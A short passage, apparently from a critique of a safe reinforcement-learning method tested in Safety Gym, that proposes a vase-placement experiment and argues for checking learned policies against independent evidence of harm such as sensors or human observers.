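A direct experiment would be easy to run, since IC4SRL's tests already used Safety Gym. Researchers could add fragile vases to the Goal task but leave them out of both the extrinsic cost and the network's inputs. They could then train agents with and without the intrinsic cost and count the vases each group hit. Placing the vases next to hazards in some runs and far from them in others would test the calculation above. He et al. report no such experiment.

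A designer can also check the winning policy against evidence the search never used, such as a tilt sensor that registers falls, repair records, or a person watching a sample of episodes. In the warehouse, 100 trips across the wet patch would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one fall. The check works because it measures harm directly, whether or not anyone listed the wet floor beforehand.
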